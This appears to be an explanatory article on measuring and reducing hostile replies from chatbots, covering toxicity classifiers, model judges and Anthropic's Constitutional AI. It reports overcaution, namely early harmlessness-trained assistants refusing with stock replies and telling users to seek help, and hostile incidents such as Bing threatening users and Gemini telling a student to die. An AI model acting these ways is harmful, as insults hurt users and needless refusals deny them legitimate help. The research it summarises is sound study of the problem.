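# Reducing hostile responses from language models by constitutional training and by supervisor models

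## What is a hostile response, and why do language models give them?

A hostile response is a reply in which a language model insults, threatens, belittles or mocks the person it is addressing, openly or by implication. Language models are programs that produce text by predicting how writing continues, and they run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Developers have two broad ways to make hostile responses rarer. They can train the model further, often guided by a constitution, which is a written set of principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, works this way. Or they can leave the model as it is and add a supervisor model, a separate model that checks, chooses, steers or rewrites replies before a user sees them.

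Suppose a customer writes to a shop's chatbot, "You got my order wrong again, you useless machine." The main model, which writes the replies, drafts "Maybe learn to read the form before blaming me." The draft is hostile because it implies that the customer can't read, even though it contains no swearing or threats. It would still be hostile if the customer had filled in the form wrongly. The model could make the same correction without belittling the customer by writing "The form lists a medium, so the warehouse sent a medium."

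### Who is the target?

A hostile response is aimed at the user, though people often group it with toxic text about third parties. A racist joke that a user requested is toxic, but it doesn't target the user, who may enjoy it. Dangerous information is a separate problem, since a model can politely explain how to make a poison. Fiction can also contain insults that aren't aimed at the user, as when a novelist requests a villain's tirade.

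The distinction matters in practice because a tool that finds offensive text does not necessarily find attacks on the person in the conversation. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) encountered this problem in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, a study of hostility from users to models. They took 223 user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harassment or hate, but in which their own list of hostile phrases had found nothing. A language model then judged the content to be aimed at the assistant in only 8.1% of these messages. Most of the others were requests for toxic material.

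Hostility can also be implied. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026) describes three ways in which people do this. A speaker can use conspicuously exaggerated wording, as when a talent-show judge calls a contestant the worst singer in the world. A polite phrase can clash with its context, as in "thank you for ruining my day". Or the behaviour can be wrong for the situation, as when a child tells a parent to be quiet. In a small earlier study by Culpeper, people rated departures from stock insults as more impolite than stock insults, other things being equal, so implied hostility isn't necessarily milder.

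### From human text to a reply

A language model's training usually begins with pretraining, in which developers train a network on a vast amount of human writing, such as books, news and forum threads. The network has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. This sum includes no reward for kindness, and each token in a forum quarrel counts as much as one in a chemistry textbook. To predict quarrels well, the network has to assign a fairly high probability to a retort after an insult.

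In the next stage, fine-tuning, the developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of example conversations in which an assistant answers well. The training calculations can stay the same, but because the text is different, the model's continuations come to resemble the assistant's answers in the examples.

Then comes reinforcement learning with a preference model. Human annotators look at two replies to the same message and mark the better one. A model can also make these judgements, which is what "AI feedback" means. From many such comparisons the developers train a preference model, which gives any reply a score r. A common formula connects scores to choices:

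P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A, and if A scores two points higher, the chance is about 88%. The main model writes replies, the preference model scores them, and the training program adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. If annotators keep preferring an apology and a question about the order to the retort about reading the form, the retort's score drops and the model produces it less often. The model can still produce it, because each reply is a draw from a probability distribution and the preference model has learned only from the comparisons it got.

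A language model's weights normally stay fixed at inference time, when the finished model is answering users. The model receives a context (the operator's instructions and the conversation so far) and generates its reply one token at a time. Any adaptation within a conversation therefore comes from the context.

A developer can therefore intervene in two places. Training changes the weights so that the model is unlikely to produce the rude draft. A supervisor model works at inference time, checking a draft that is finished or still being written, and can stop the sentence about the form before the customer reads it. The computation for training is mostly done once per model, whereas supervision adds some to every reply.

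### Why the rude draft comes up at all

The simplest explanation is that language models imitate people, who tend to answer rudeness with rudeness. Tantucci and Culpeper base their study on a principle they proposed in 2021, that speakers feel pressure to match the politeness or impoliteness they receive. Text written by people contains this habit, so a model trained to predict such text learns it.

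A second explanation is that the model continues the tone of the conversation. It predicts what follows from all of the preceding text, including its tone, so a formal letter gets a formal answer without anyone asking for one. Insults such as "You useless machine" affect its predictions in the same way. After ten exchanges of abuse, the context contains a good deal of evidence that the text is a fight, which makes a hostile reply more likely.

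Personas are a third reason models give hostile responses. After pretraining, a model can continue a text in almost any character's voice, and later training makes one character, the polite assistant, the default. An operator can specify a different character in the instructions ("a sarcastic bartender"), or a user can bring one out through role-play, and the model adopts that character's manners too. The public evidence for this explanation is mostly anecdotal, while tone-copying has been tested in something closer to an experiment.

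### The Lancaster parking disputes

Tantucci and Culpeper took five real arguments over parking spaces from YouTube clips that the uploaders had labelled "rude" or "nasty". At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 the setting and the whole human argument so far, including the latest turn, and asked for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another. They then asked the model to explain its reply. This let them compare the five real conversations with five consisting of the model's answers to each human turn.

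They scored every turn with a formula:

impoliteness = 2 × (impolite formulae) + (impolite words) + (1 if the turn targets "you") + (scaled word count)

An impolite formula is a stock construction for insulting or threatening someone. Before length is counted, "idiot" alone scores 3 points, two for the formula and one for the word, and "you fucking idiot" scores 5. The length term averages zero, so short turns lose points. One man's threat to have a driver arrested if she touched him with the car scored 4.9, with two points for the threat formula, one for "you" and 1.9 for its twenty words. His next turn, "No", scored −1.3.

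The score measures how much effort a speaker puts into being openly rude, not how insulted anyone feels. It also leaves out implied insults, which the two linguists recorded separately. The chatbot's line about reading the form has no taboo word and no "you", and its length of nine words is close to average, so it would score roughly zero unless a coder counted "learn to read" as a stock formula.

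On this measure the humans were ruder. The model's turns averaged 1.04 points, and the human turns averaged 0.53 points more. The 95% credible interval for the difference was 0.08 to 0.97 (the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right). Much of the gap came from vocabulary, with humans using about 0.38 impolite words per turn and the model about 0.12.

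Tantucci and Culpeper then asked how closely each turn matched the impoliteness of the turn it answered. Humans and the model differed by only 0.10, and they conclude that the model reciprocated impoliteness much as people do. The interval around that figure runs from −0.44 to 0.65, so although the study detected no difference, it does not rule out one as large as the overall gap in rudeness.

The result on implied insults is clearer, and it matters more for reducing hostile responses because a model that rarely swears can still belittle people. ChatGPT used implied insults in 27% of its turns, compared with 9% for the humans. In one dispute over parking, a man threatened to splatter another man's glasses across his face. The other man replied with a string of obscenities, while ChatGPT replied, "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" Tantucci and Culpeper regard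 such sarcasm as a way of calming the conflict, and in both sets of conversations it was associated with less impolite responses. Some of that association may come from the impoliteness score, which gives no points for sarcasm.

The model's open rudeness also grew as the disputes went on, by 0.08 points per turn (interval 0.01 to 0.14). Later in the disputes, it produced lines such as "I swear I'll key your fucking car". It was occasionally ruder than the humans. In one case, a woman had actually said "Excuse me" and asked someone to move, but ChatGPT's version of her opened with "Jesus, get a grip".

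The experiment does not establish Tantucci's claim, in Lancaster University's press summary *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, that AI can escalate when humans do, "effectively overruling the very moral safeguards designed to prevent this". The researchers asked ChatGPT what a furious man in a car park would plausibly say next, and foul language is a fairly accurate answer to that question. Nobody insulted ChatGPT itself. The researchers insist that they asked for responses and never for a reproduction of the quarrel, but the prompt named the speaker whose line the model had to supply. The model's language may have worsened over time simply because the context held the real human turns, and disputes like these tend to heat up. By the definition above, none of the insults was a hostile response, because they were addressed to a party to the quarrel and not to the user. A direct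 test would aim the same abuse at a model in its ordinary role as an assistant and score its replies.

Tantucci and Culpeper also argue more broadly that developers want models both to behave like humans and to behave well, but humans often behave badly, so the conflict has no clear solution. This is persuasive for pretraining, which is only imitation. It is much less persuasive for reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for a high score whether or not a human would have written the reply. In their own first result, the model was less rude than humans even when its task was to write an angry person's next line.

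### Tay, Bing and Gemini

In three well-known incidents the chatbot was speaking for itself, to the public or to its own user.

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it had the persona of a young, good-natured American woman, and within hours it was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then generating its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Two days after the launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay is an imperfect precedent because it predates the network design behind today's models, and because such remarks are toxic text about third parties more than attacks on the person addressed.

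The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 is a much better fit. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, used one of its replies to a user as a headline, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". According to GeekWire, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described meeting what seemed to be a split personality in the chatbot and said he could not sleep afterwards. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of use, that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke replies outside "our designed tone". It gave two causes, which Windows Central reprinted in *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model at times tried to "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked". The second cause is tone-copying, reported by a developer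 about its own product and users, which is evidence the parking study lacks. However, Microsoft stated this as a belief in a blog post and published no data to support it.

Google's chatbot Gemini has given a hostile response without apparent provocation. In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using it for homework on the problems of ageing adults when it called the student "a waste of time and resources" and ended its reply with "Please die. Please.", as CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reported. The title of Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die* describes the preceding questions as "pretty basic research queries", so Gemini apparently had no hostile tone to copy. A developer who guarded only against provoked hostility would have missed this response. Google acknowledged that the reply broke its policies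 and said it had acted to prevent similar ones. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* quotes Google's explanation that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", but this does not identify the cause, which remains unknown.

### How often users are hostile first

Figures for how many users have ever been rude to a chatbot are very different from figures for how often users are rude. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that most respondents to a survey by Tidio, a chatbot vendor, had sworn at a chatbot at least once. Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026) reports that a third of American users have sworn at or insulted one, by the company Searchable's count. Searchable analysed messages rather than polling users. It found 19.1 abusive expressions per 10,000 words in about 8 million messages sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude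 from September 2025 to September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026).

The other kind counts conversations or messages, and gives far lower figures. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from April and May 2026. An automated classifier labelled the user as rude (dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning) in 0.9% of them, and as merely blunt (giving bare commands with no softening) in 81.5%. The true share of rude conversations may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic had already removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies, and some of those were presumably abusive.

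Zeng and colleagues studied 777,453 English conversations from 2023, an older sample with rougher users. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare models. Their two detectors together flagged about 5% of user messages. After narrowing the categories and correcting for wrongly flagged messages, they estimated that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant. This matches the Claude.ai figure only by coincidence, because it is a share of messages rather than conversations and includes attempts to bully a model into breaking its rules as well as insults.

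The two kinds of figure are compatible, because many users can be rude at least once while only a tiny share of conversations are rude. If each conversation had an independent 0.9% chance of rudeness, a person would have a one-in-three chance of at least one rude conversation after about 45. This is only an illustration, since real rudeness surely clusters in certain people and on certain bad days. Even at that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 90,000 rude ones.

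The angry customer with the wrong order is a typical case. 葉 (2026) reports in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* that Searchable attributed 52% of the hostile messages to chatbots that had ignored instructions, given wrong or invented answers or misunderstood the request, and another 8% to refusals and lecturing. Frustration also builds up during a conversation. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, Zeng and colleagues' detector for insults, threats and profanity flagged 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth ones. Many of these raw flags are mistaken, so the increase is more reliable than the percentages themselves. It means that much of the provocation comes late in long conversations, where Microsoft had already seen Bing's tone worsen.

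## How well can hostility be detected and measured?

Training, supervision and evaluation all depend on someone or something recognizing hostility. In training, whoever compares the replies has to notice which one is hostile, or the preference model learns nothing about hostility. At inference time, a supervisor has to notice hostility in a draft, and in evaluation, a judge has to count the hostile replies that remain. If all of these judges respond mainly to swearing, the shop chatbot's "Maybe learn to read the form before blaming me" would earn a decent score in training, pass the supervisor and count as harmless in the evaluation, so nobody would see a problem.

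### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores any text for toxicity. Developers train it on labelled comments, and it is usually much smaller than a chatbot. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. It also gives separate scores for insults, threats and profanity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the tool, reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

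Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the service's last day and offers no migration support. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still compare its successors with it.

Perspective works fairly well on the kind of text it was built for. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) report in *RealToxicityPrompts* that three of them judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88%. On text from GPT-2, an early language model, agreement was 80%. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters, so an insult at the end of a long chatbot reply has no effect on the score.

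### RealToxicityPrompts and the worst of 25

Gehman and colleagues also built a widely used benchmark. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. A language model receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, which Perspective then scores. The main metric, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged across all N prompts:

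EMT = (1/N) × Σ max(t₁, …, t₂₅)

This worst-case measure uses the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations. If 24 continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.9, the prompt contributes 0.9, although the average is only 0.08. GPT-3 scored 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on non-toxic prompts. The benchmark also counts how often at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic, which for GPT-3 happened with half of the non-toxic prompts. A model with only 2.7% toxic continuations would get the same result if every prompt carried equal risk, because 1 − 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5.

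The maximum also tends to rise with the number of continuations, so figures from different set-ups aren't comparable. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark of the same kind, uses ten continuations and reports average toxicity as well as the maximum. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the maximum, and reports 0.86 for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on another set of toxic prompts.

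A more serious problem is that Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, often without announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the benchmark's prompts in February 2023 and found that the number counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. It also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a large public benchmark suite, which caused 24 changes in the toxicity ranking and moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd. Any older paper that compared its own new scores with another paper's published scores may therefore have reported an improvement that came from changes to Perspective rather than from its method. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check this by rescoring the old outputs.

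The benchmark has another limit as a measure of hostile responses, and rescoring wouldn't fix it. The model continues a stranger's sentence rather than answering a user. A high score shows that the model can produce toxic text, but this is weak evidence about whether it would insult its user.

### Elo scores

Researchers can also show people two replies, ask which is better, and turn the wins and losses into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. Anthropic reported its first Constitutional AI results this way. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, then

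P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A gap of 100 Elo points means that people prefer the higher-rated model's reply about 64% of the time, and a gap of 200 means about 76%. The preference model's formula gives the same curve in different units, with one point of preference score equal to about 174 Elo points. The predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating doesn't change them.

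An Elo gap is a poor measure of how often a model is hostile. Suppose model A is never hostile, model B is hostile in 2% of its replies, and the two are otherwise equally good. If people always reject the hostile reply and otherwise choose at random, A wins 51% of comparisons, a gap of only 7 points. B would have to be hostile in 28% of its replies to fall 100 points behind through hostility alone. Most large Elo gaps must therefore reflect something else as well, unless the researchers chose prompts that provoke hostility. Elo scores can show which of two models people find more pleasant or less harmful overall, but rare hostile replies barely affect them.

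### Language models as judges

The newer method is to give a general-purpose language model a written instruction, such as "Rate the toxicity of this text from 1 to 7." Its great advantage over Perspective is that a developer can write "insults, threatens, belittles or mocks the user" into the instruction and include the whole conversation.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent language models rate the toxicity of 521 AI-written sentences, using three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. Fifteen people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. A language model's mean rating differed from the human mean by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.82 for Perspective and 1.03 for Detoxify, an open-source classifier. Both classifiers rated the sentences less toxic than people did.

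The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because Perspective estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe it is. A mild insult that everyone recognises should get a high probability, so converting that probability to a severity score creates errors even when the classifier is working as intended. The average of 0.16 also makes the language models look more exact than they were, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In 83% of the set-ups, the typical error on a single sentence was more than half a point.

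Small design choices also affected the ratings. A scale from −3 to 3 raised toxicity ratings by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because the models took zero to mean "neutral", and changing only the scale could shift a judge's ratings by as much as 0.93 points. No model was consistently best. GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten in four set-ups and ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35%. This is cheap for a study, but it triples the cost of a supervisor that checks every reply.

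How close is this to human performance? People disagree about tone, so the fair benchmark is how well they agree with each other. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, compared its model judge with six annotators. The judge agreed with the annotators on 86.7% of labels (κ = 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% (κ = 0.76). The labels covered breaches of a broad rubric, not hostility in particular. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), which studied live chat on the game-streaming site Twitch, reports κ = 0.53 between a model and three game researchers on toxicity, and 0.55 among the researchers. Both samples are small, but together they suggest that a good model judge agrees with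 people about as well as people agree with each other, although agreement on the Twitch messages was not very high.

In the same study, when the labellers sorted the toxic messages into types, 30.6% of all disagreements were cases in which the model chose "bullying" and a person chose "profanity". Confusing a curse with an attack on someone is a serious error when detecting hostile responses, because the target matters more than the vocabulary.

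Language models can also agree well with each other and still share a bias. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested this on social media comments that thousands of people had already rated with a ten-question survey about hatefulness. They modelled the odds that a rater picks answer k over the next milder one:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how much hatefulness the question requires, α is the rater's personal threshold, and τ_k is the additional threshold for answer k. They estimated θ and δ from the human ratings, held them fixed, and then estimated α for nine language models. All nine had lower thresholds than the median person, so they flagged hatefulness more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds. Reversing the order of the questions also shifted the answers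 of the four least capable of the nine. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to a more hateful answer fell by nearly half.

A low threshold for flagging hostility might be tolerable in a supervisor that only sends responses for further review. It is riskier in training, because a model rewarded by an oversensitive judge will learn to avoid harmless bluntness and jokes as well as hostility.

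### Sarcasm, earlier turns and other languages

Implied insults are the hardest cases for classifiers, and chatbots seem to use them often. In the Lancaster parking disputes, ChatGPT used them three times as often as the humans did. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge. They also cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress, who can be uncivil without swearing. At its best threshold, Perspective matched human labels of incivility with an F1 score of 0.33, on a scale that combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

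Language models should do better, since they know much more about how people use language. The linguists Marta Andersson and Dan McIntyre examined this in *Can ChatGPT recognize impoliteness?*, an article in the Journal of Pragmatics. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says they found moderate success on irony, metaphor and indirect speech, but continued trouble with subtle social cues. This is thin evidence about impoliteness, because it comes from a one-sentence summary in a literature review and the topics listed don't quite match the article's title.

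Earlier turns can reverse the meaning of a reply. "Great work" is praise after a user passes an exam and mockery after the user accidentally deletes a thesis. Perspective gives both the same score when it receives only the reply. A language model can receive the earlier turns too, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff used isolated sentences and Sachdeva and Boudol used single comments, so their results don't show how well a model uses earlier turns. This gap in the evidence is serious because hostility towards chatbots becomes more common late in long conversations.

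Performance also varies by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A threshold of 0.5 would let the Hindi insult through while blocking some ordinary German. A company that tests its detector only in English won't notice either error.

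### Dialect and mentions of minority groups

Classifiers sometimes flag text that attacks nobody. Jigsaw found in early tests that its Perspective classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Other researchers found that Perspective and similar classifiers overestimate toxicity in African-American English. Gehman and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the classifiers' reliance on individual words. If "gay" appears mostly in insults in the training comments, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as evidence of an insult.

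*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) measured the dialect effect on text from a language model. The prompts were tweets, some in African-American English and others in a dialect associated with white Americans. Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the others. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10, so most of the apparent gap in the model's behaviour seems to have come from the classifier.

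Jigsaw published the identity-term failure and ran a public competition to reduce it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider. Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions but still warn of bias against vulnerable minorities. Another remedy, proposed by Sap and colleagues, is to draw annotators' attention to a writer's race and dialect before they label a text. Welbl and colleagues mention this method but did not use it.

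Replacing classifiers with language models changes the bias without removing it. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, all nine models flagged comments aimed at Muslims more readily than their general thresholds predicted, and most flagged comments aimed at gay people less readily. In a chatbot, a biased supervisor may block or rewrite friendly replies to a gay user who asks about coming out. If the same supervisor supplies the training reward, the chatbot may learn to avoid the subject.

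### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 100 are hostile. A detector catches 95% of the hostile replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It therefore flags 95 hostile replies and about 5,000 that are not hostile, so only about 2% of the flagged replies are hostile.

The detector's false alarms outnumber its correct flags because hostile replies are rare, not because the detector is faulty. Acceptable replies outnumber hostile ones by nearly 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on acceptable replies produces more false alarms than there are hostile replies to find. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, since a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

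A high score is also weaker evidence of hostility when hostility is rare. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set of comments that was half toxic, so a score of 0.9 means, at best, odds of 9 to 1 that a comment from such a set is toxic. Where only one reply in 10,000 is toxic, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%.

Counting becomes difficult as well. A researcher who took the flags at face value would report a hostility rate of 0.51%, about 51 times the true figure. The standard correction is

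true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives the right answer only if the researcher knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the true rate is 0.5% but the researcher believes it is 0.49%, the estimate will be 206 hostile replies instead of 100. For rare hostility, it is safer to have people read a sample of the flagged replies, and a sample of the unflagged ones to look for misses.

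The problem gets worse as the main model improves. If training cut the hostile replies from 100 to 10, the same detector would still raise about 5,000 false alarms, and only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Similarly, Welbl and colleagues found that human raters judged most of the high-scoring continuations on Perspective from their strongly detoxified model to be harmless. Among the outputs of their most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might have removed more harmless text about gay people but very little toxicity.

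A developer can adjust the balance by moving the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a reply. Raising it produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the opposite. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same detector.

| Threshold | Hostile replies caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are hostile |
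|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 2% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 500 | 14% |

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 15 more hostile replies but adds 4,500 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 300 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving to the low threshold catches 4 more but adds about 25,000 false alarms, or about 6,250 for each extra reply caught. Catching a reply that tells a distressed student to die could well justify that many, but catching a sarcastic remark about an order form probably wouldn't. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does with a flagged reply. A gate that blocks a good reply leaves the user without an answer, whereas a rewriter may only make it a little blander, so a rewriter can reasonably use a lower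 threshold.

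## How does Constitutional AI train hostility out of a model?

A judge has an easier task during training than a supervisor, which has to find a few hostile replies among perhaps a million acceptable ones. Developers can give the model prompts designed to provoke bad replies, and the judge only has to decide which of two replies to the same prompt is better. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a language model can do this judging, guided by a short list of written principles. In the first stage of their method, supervised learning, a model corrects its own replies, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the corrections. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model compares pairs of replies, and its judgements help to determine the reward.

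### Why Anthropic stopped asking people to label harm

Anthropic was already trying to build assistants that were helpful, honest and harmless. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that a harmless assistant should not be offensive, "either directly or through subtext or bias". That standard rules out the shop chatbot's reply, "Maybe learn to read the form before blaming me."

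Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then trained an assistant on human judgements of harm. They hired crowdworkers, people who do paid tasks online, to "red-team" the model, which means trying to provoke it into bad behaviour such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language. At each turn the model gave two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, deciding for themselves what "harmful" meant. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

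This training made the assistant much less harmful, but also evasive. It answered sensitive questions with stock replies such as "I can't answer that", and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Some early versions told users to seek professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure.

The researchers blamed their data. A stock refusal is nearly always less harmful than a reply that goes wrong, and it is much easier to learn than a good answer. The workers were also choosing the worse reply at every turn, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a difficult conversation going well. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain what was wrong with a harmful request and perhaps talk the user out of it.

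Constitutional AI was meant to produce an assistant that avoids offensive replies without becoming evasive. An evasive reply avoids hostility but leaves the angry customer with the wrong order and no explanation. The method also makes the goals of training easier to read and change, because they are written as 16 principles instead of being spread across tens of thousands of labels, which nobody can take in. A developer can rewrite a principle without collecting new human labels for harm.

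### The supervised stage: draft, critique, revise

The supervised stage starts with a model trained on human feedback about helpfulness alone. Such a model follows many harmful instructions, but it also follows an instruction to criticise and correct itself.

The model first answers a red-team prompt. A program then draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle in this stage is a pair of instructions, one for critiquing the reply and one for revising it. Under a typical principle, the model writes a critique of how the reply is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" and then rewrites the reply to remove all such content. The program replaces the reply with the revision, draws another principle and repeats the process, for four rounds in all.

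Suppose the prompt is the customer's "You got my order wrong again, you useless machine", and the draft is the remark about learning to read the form. Under the principle just quoted, the model might write this critique: "The reply implies that the customer can't read, which is insulting." It might then revise the draft to "The form lists a medium, so the warehouse sent a medium." In the next round, under another principle, the model might add an offer to exchange the item or leave the reply almost unchanged.

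For fine-tuning, the program keeps only the customer's message and the revised reply, and discards the draft, the critique and the principle. The trained model therefore learns to write directly the kind of reply that another model needed several steps to produce. This is called distillation. At inference time the trained model writes no critiques, so its replies need no extra computation.

Bai and colleagues ran this process on 182,831 red-team prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model produced the rest by imitating examples. Four critique-revision pairs per prompt gave about 731,000 revisions, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on all of them. To keep the model useful, they added 135,296 ordinary requests, each with two replies from the helpful model.

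Most of the 16 principles concern harm in general, and only one is mainly about warmth towards the user. Under that principle, the model should reply as a "thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist" would. If four principles are drawn at random for a draft, the chance of drawing that one at least once is about 23%. The broader principles against toxic, offensive or insensitive content could also apply to the remark about the form. Three others, on criminal activity, dangerous advice and misogyny, would give the model no reason to change it.

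The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers put a few worked examples in its context. One of these examples sets an awkward standard for tone, because it leaves a blunt rebuke of the user uncorrected. A user calls poor people lazy and self-entitled, and the assistant replies that this view is "inherently biased and harmful". The example critique is approving, and the revision repeats the reply word for word.

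### How much the critiques contribute

The researchers scored the drafts and each round of revisions with preference models trained on human labels. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. Some of that loss is intended, because removing instructions for shoplifting, for example, makes a reply less helpful to the person who asked for them. When the researchers read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later ones made smaller changes. They also warned that preference scores become less reliable as they get higher, so the gains from later rounds are less certain than the gain from the first.

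The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one sample, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. The model's next critique described this reply as "perfect". Two rounds later, its critique was that talk of illegality might be "too intense for young children", although the user hadn't mentioned children, and the model removed the point that theft is illegal. The program had presumably drawn the principle about suitability for children.

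Bai and colleagues also tried asking directly for a revision, without a critique. Critiques improved harmlessness scores for small models but made very little difference for large ones, so the instruction to rewrite apparently produces most of the improvement. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but the critiques are often wrong, so they don't reliably explain why a reply changed.

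The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores, but a longer list produced more varied revisions. This variety helps in the next stage because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model writes.

### The reinforcement learning stage: comparing replies

In this stage, the model from the supervised stage writes two replies to each red-team prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one that has only been pretrained, receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two replies, labelled A and B. The text ends with "The answer is:", and the program takes the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to A and B as the continuation and rescales them to add up to 1.

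The principles come from a second list of 16, which is much more about tone. Five of them call for a reply that is polite, friendly, respectful or cordial. One calls for what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and another for the "most thoughtful, respectful and cordial" answer. The researchers made one comparison for each of the 182,831 red-team prompts, so drawing principles at random would assign these five to about 57,000 comparisons.

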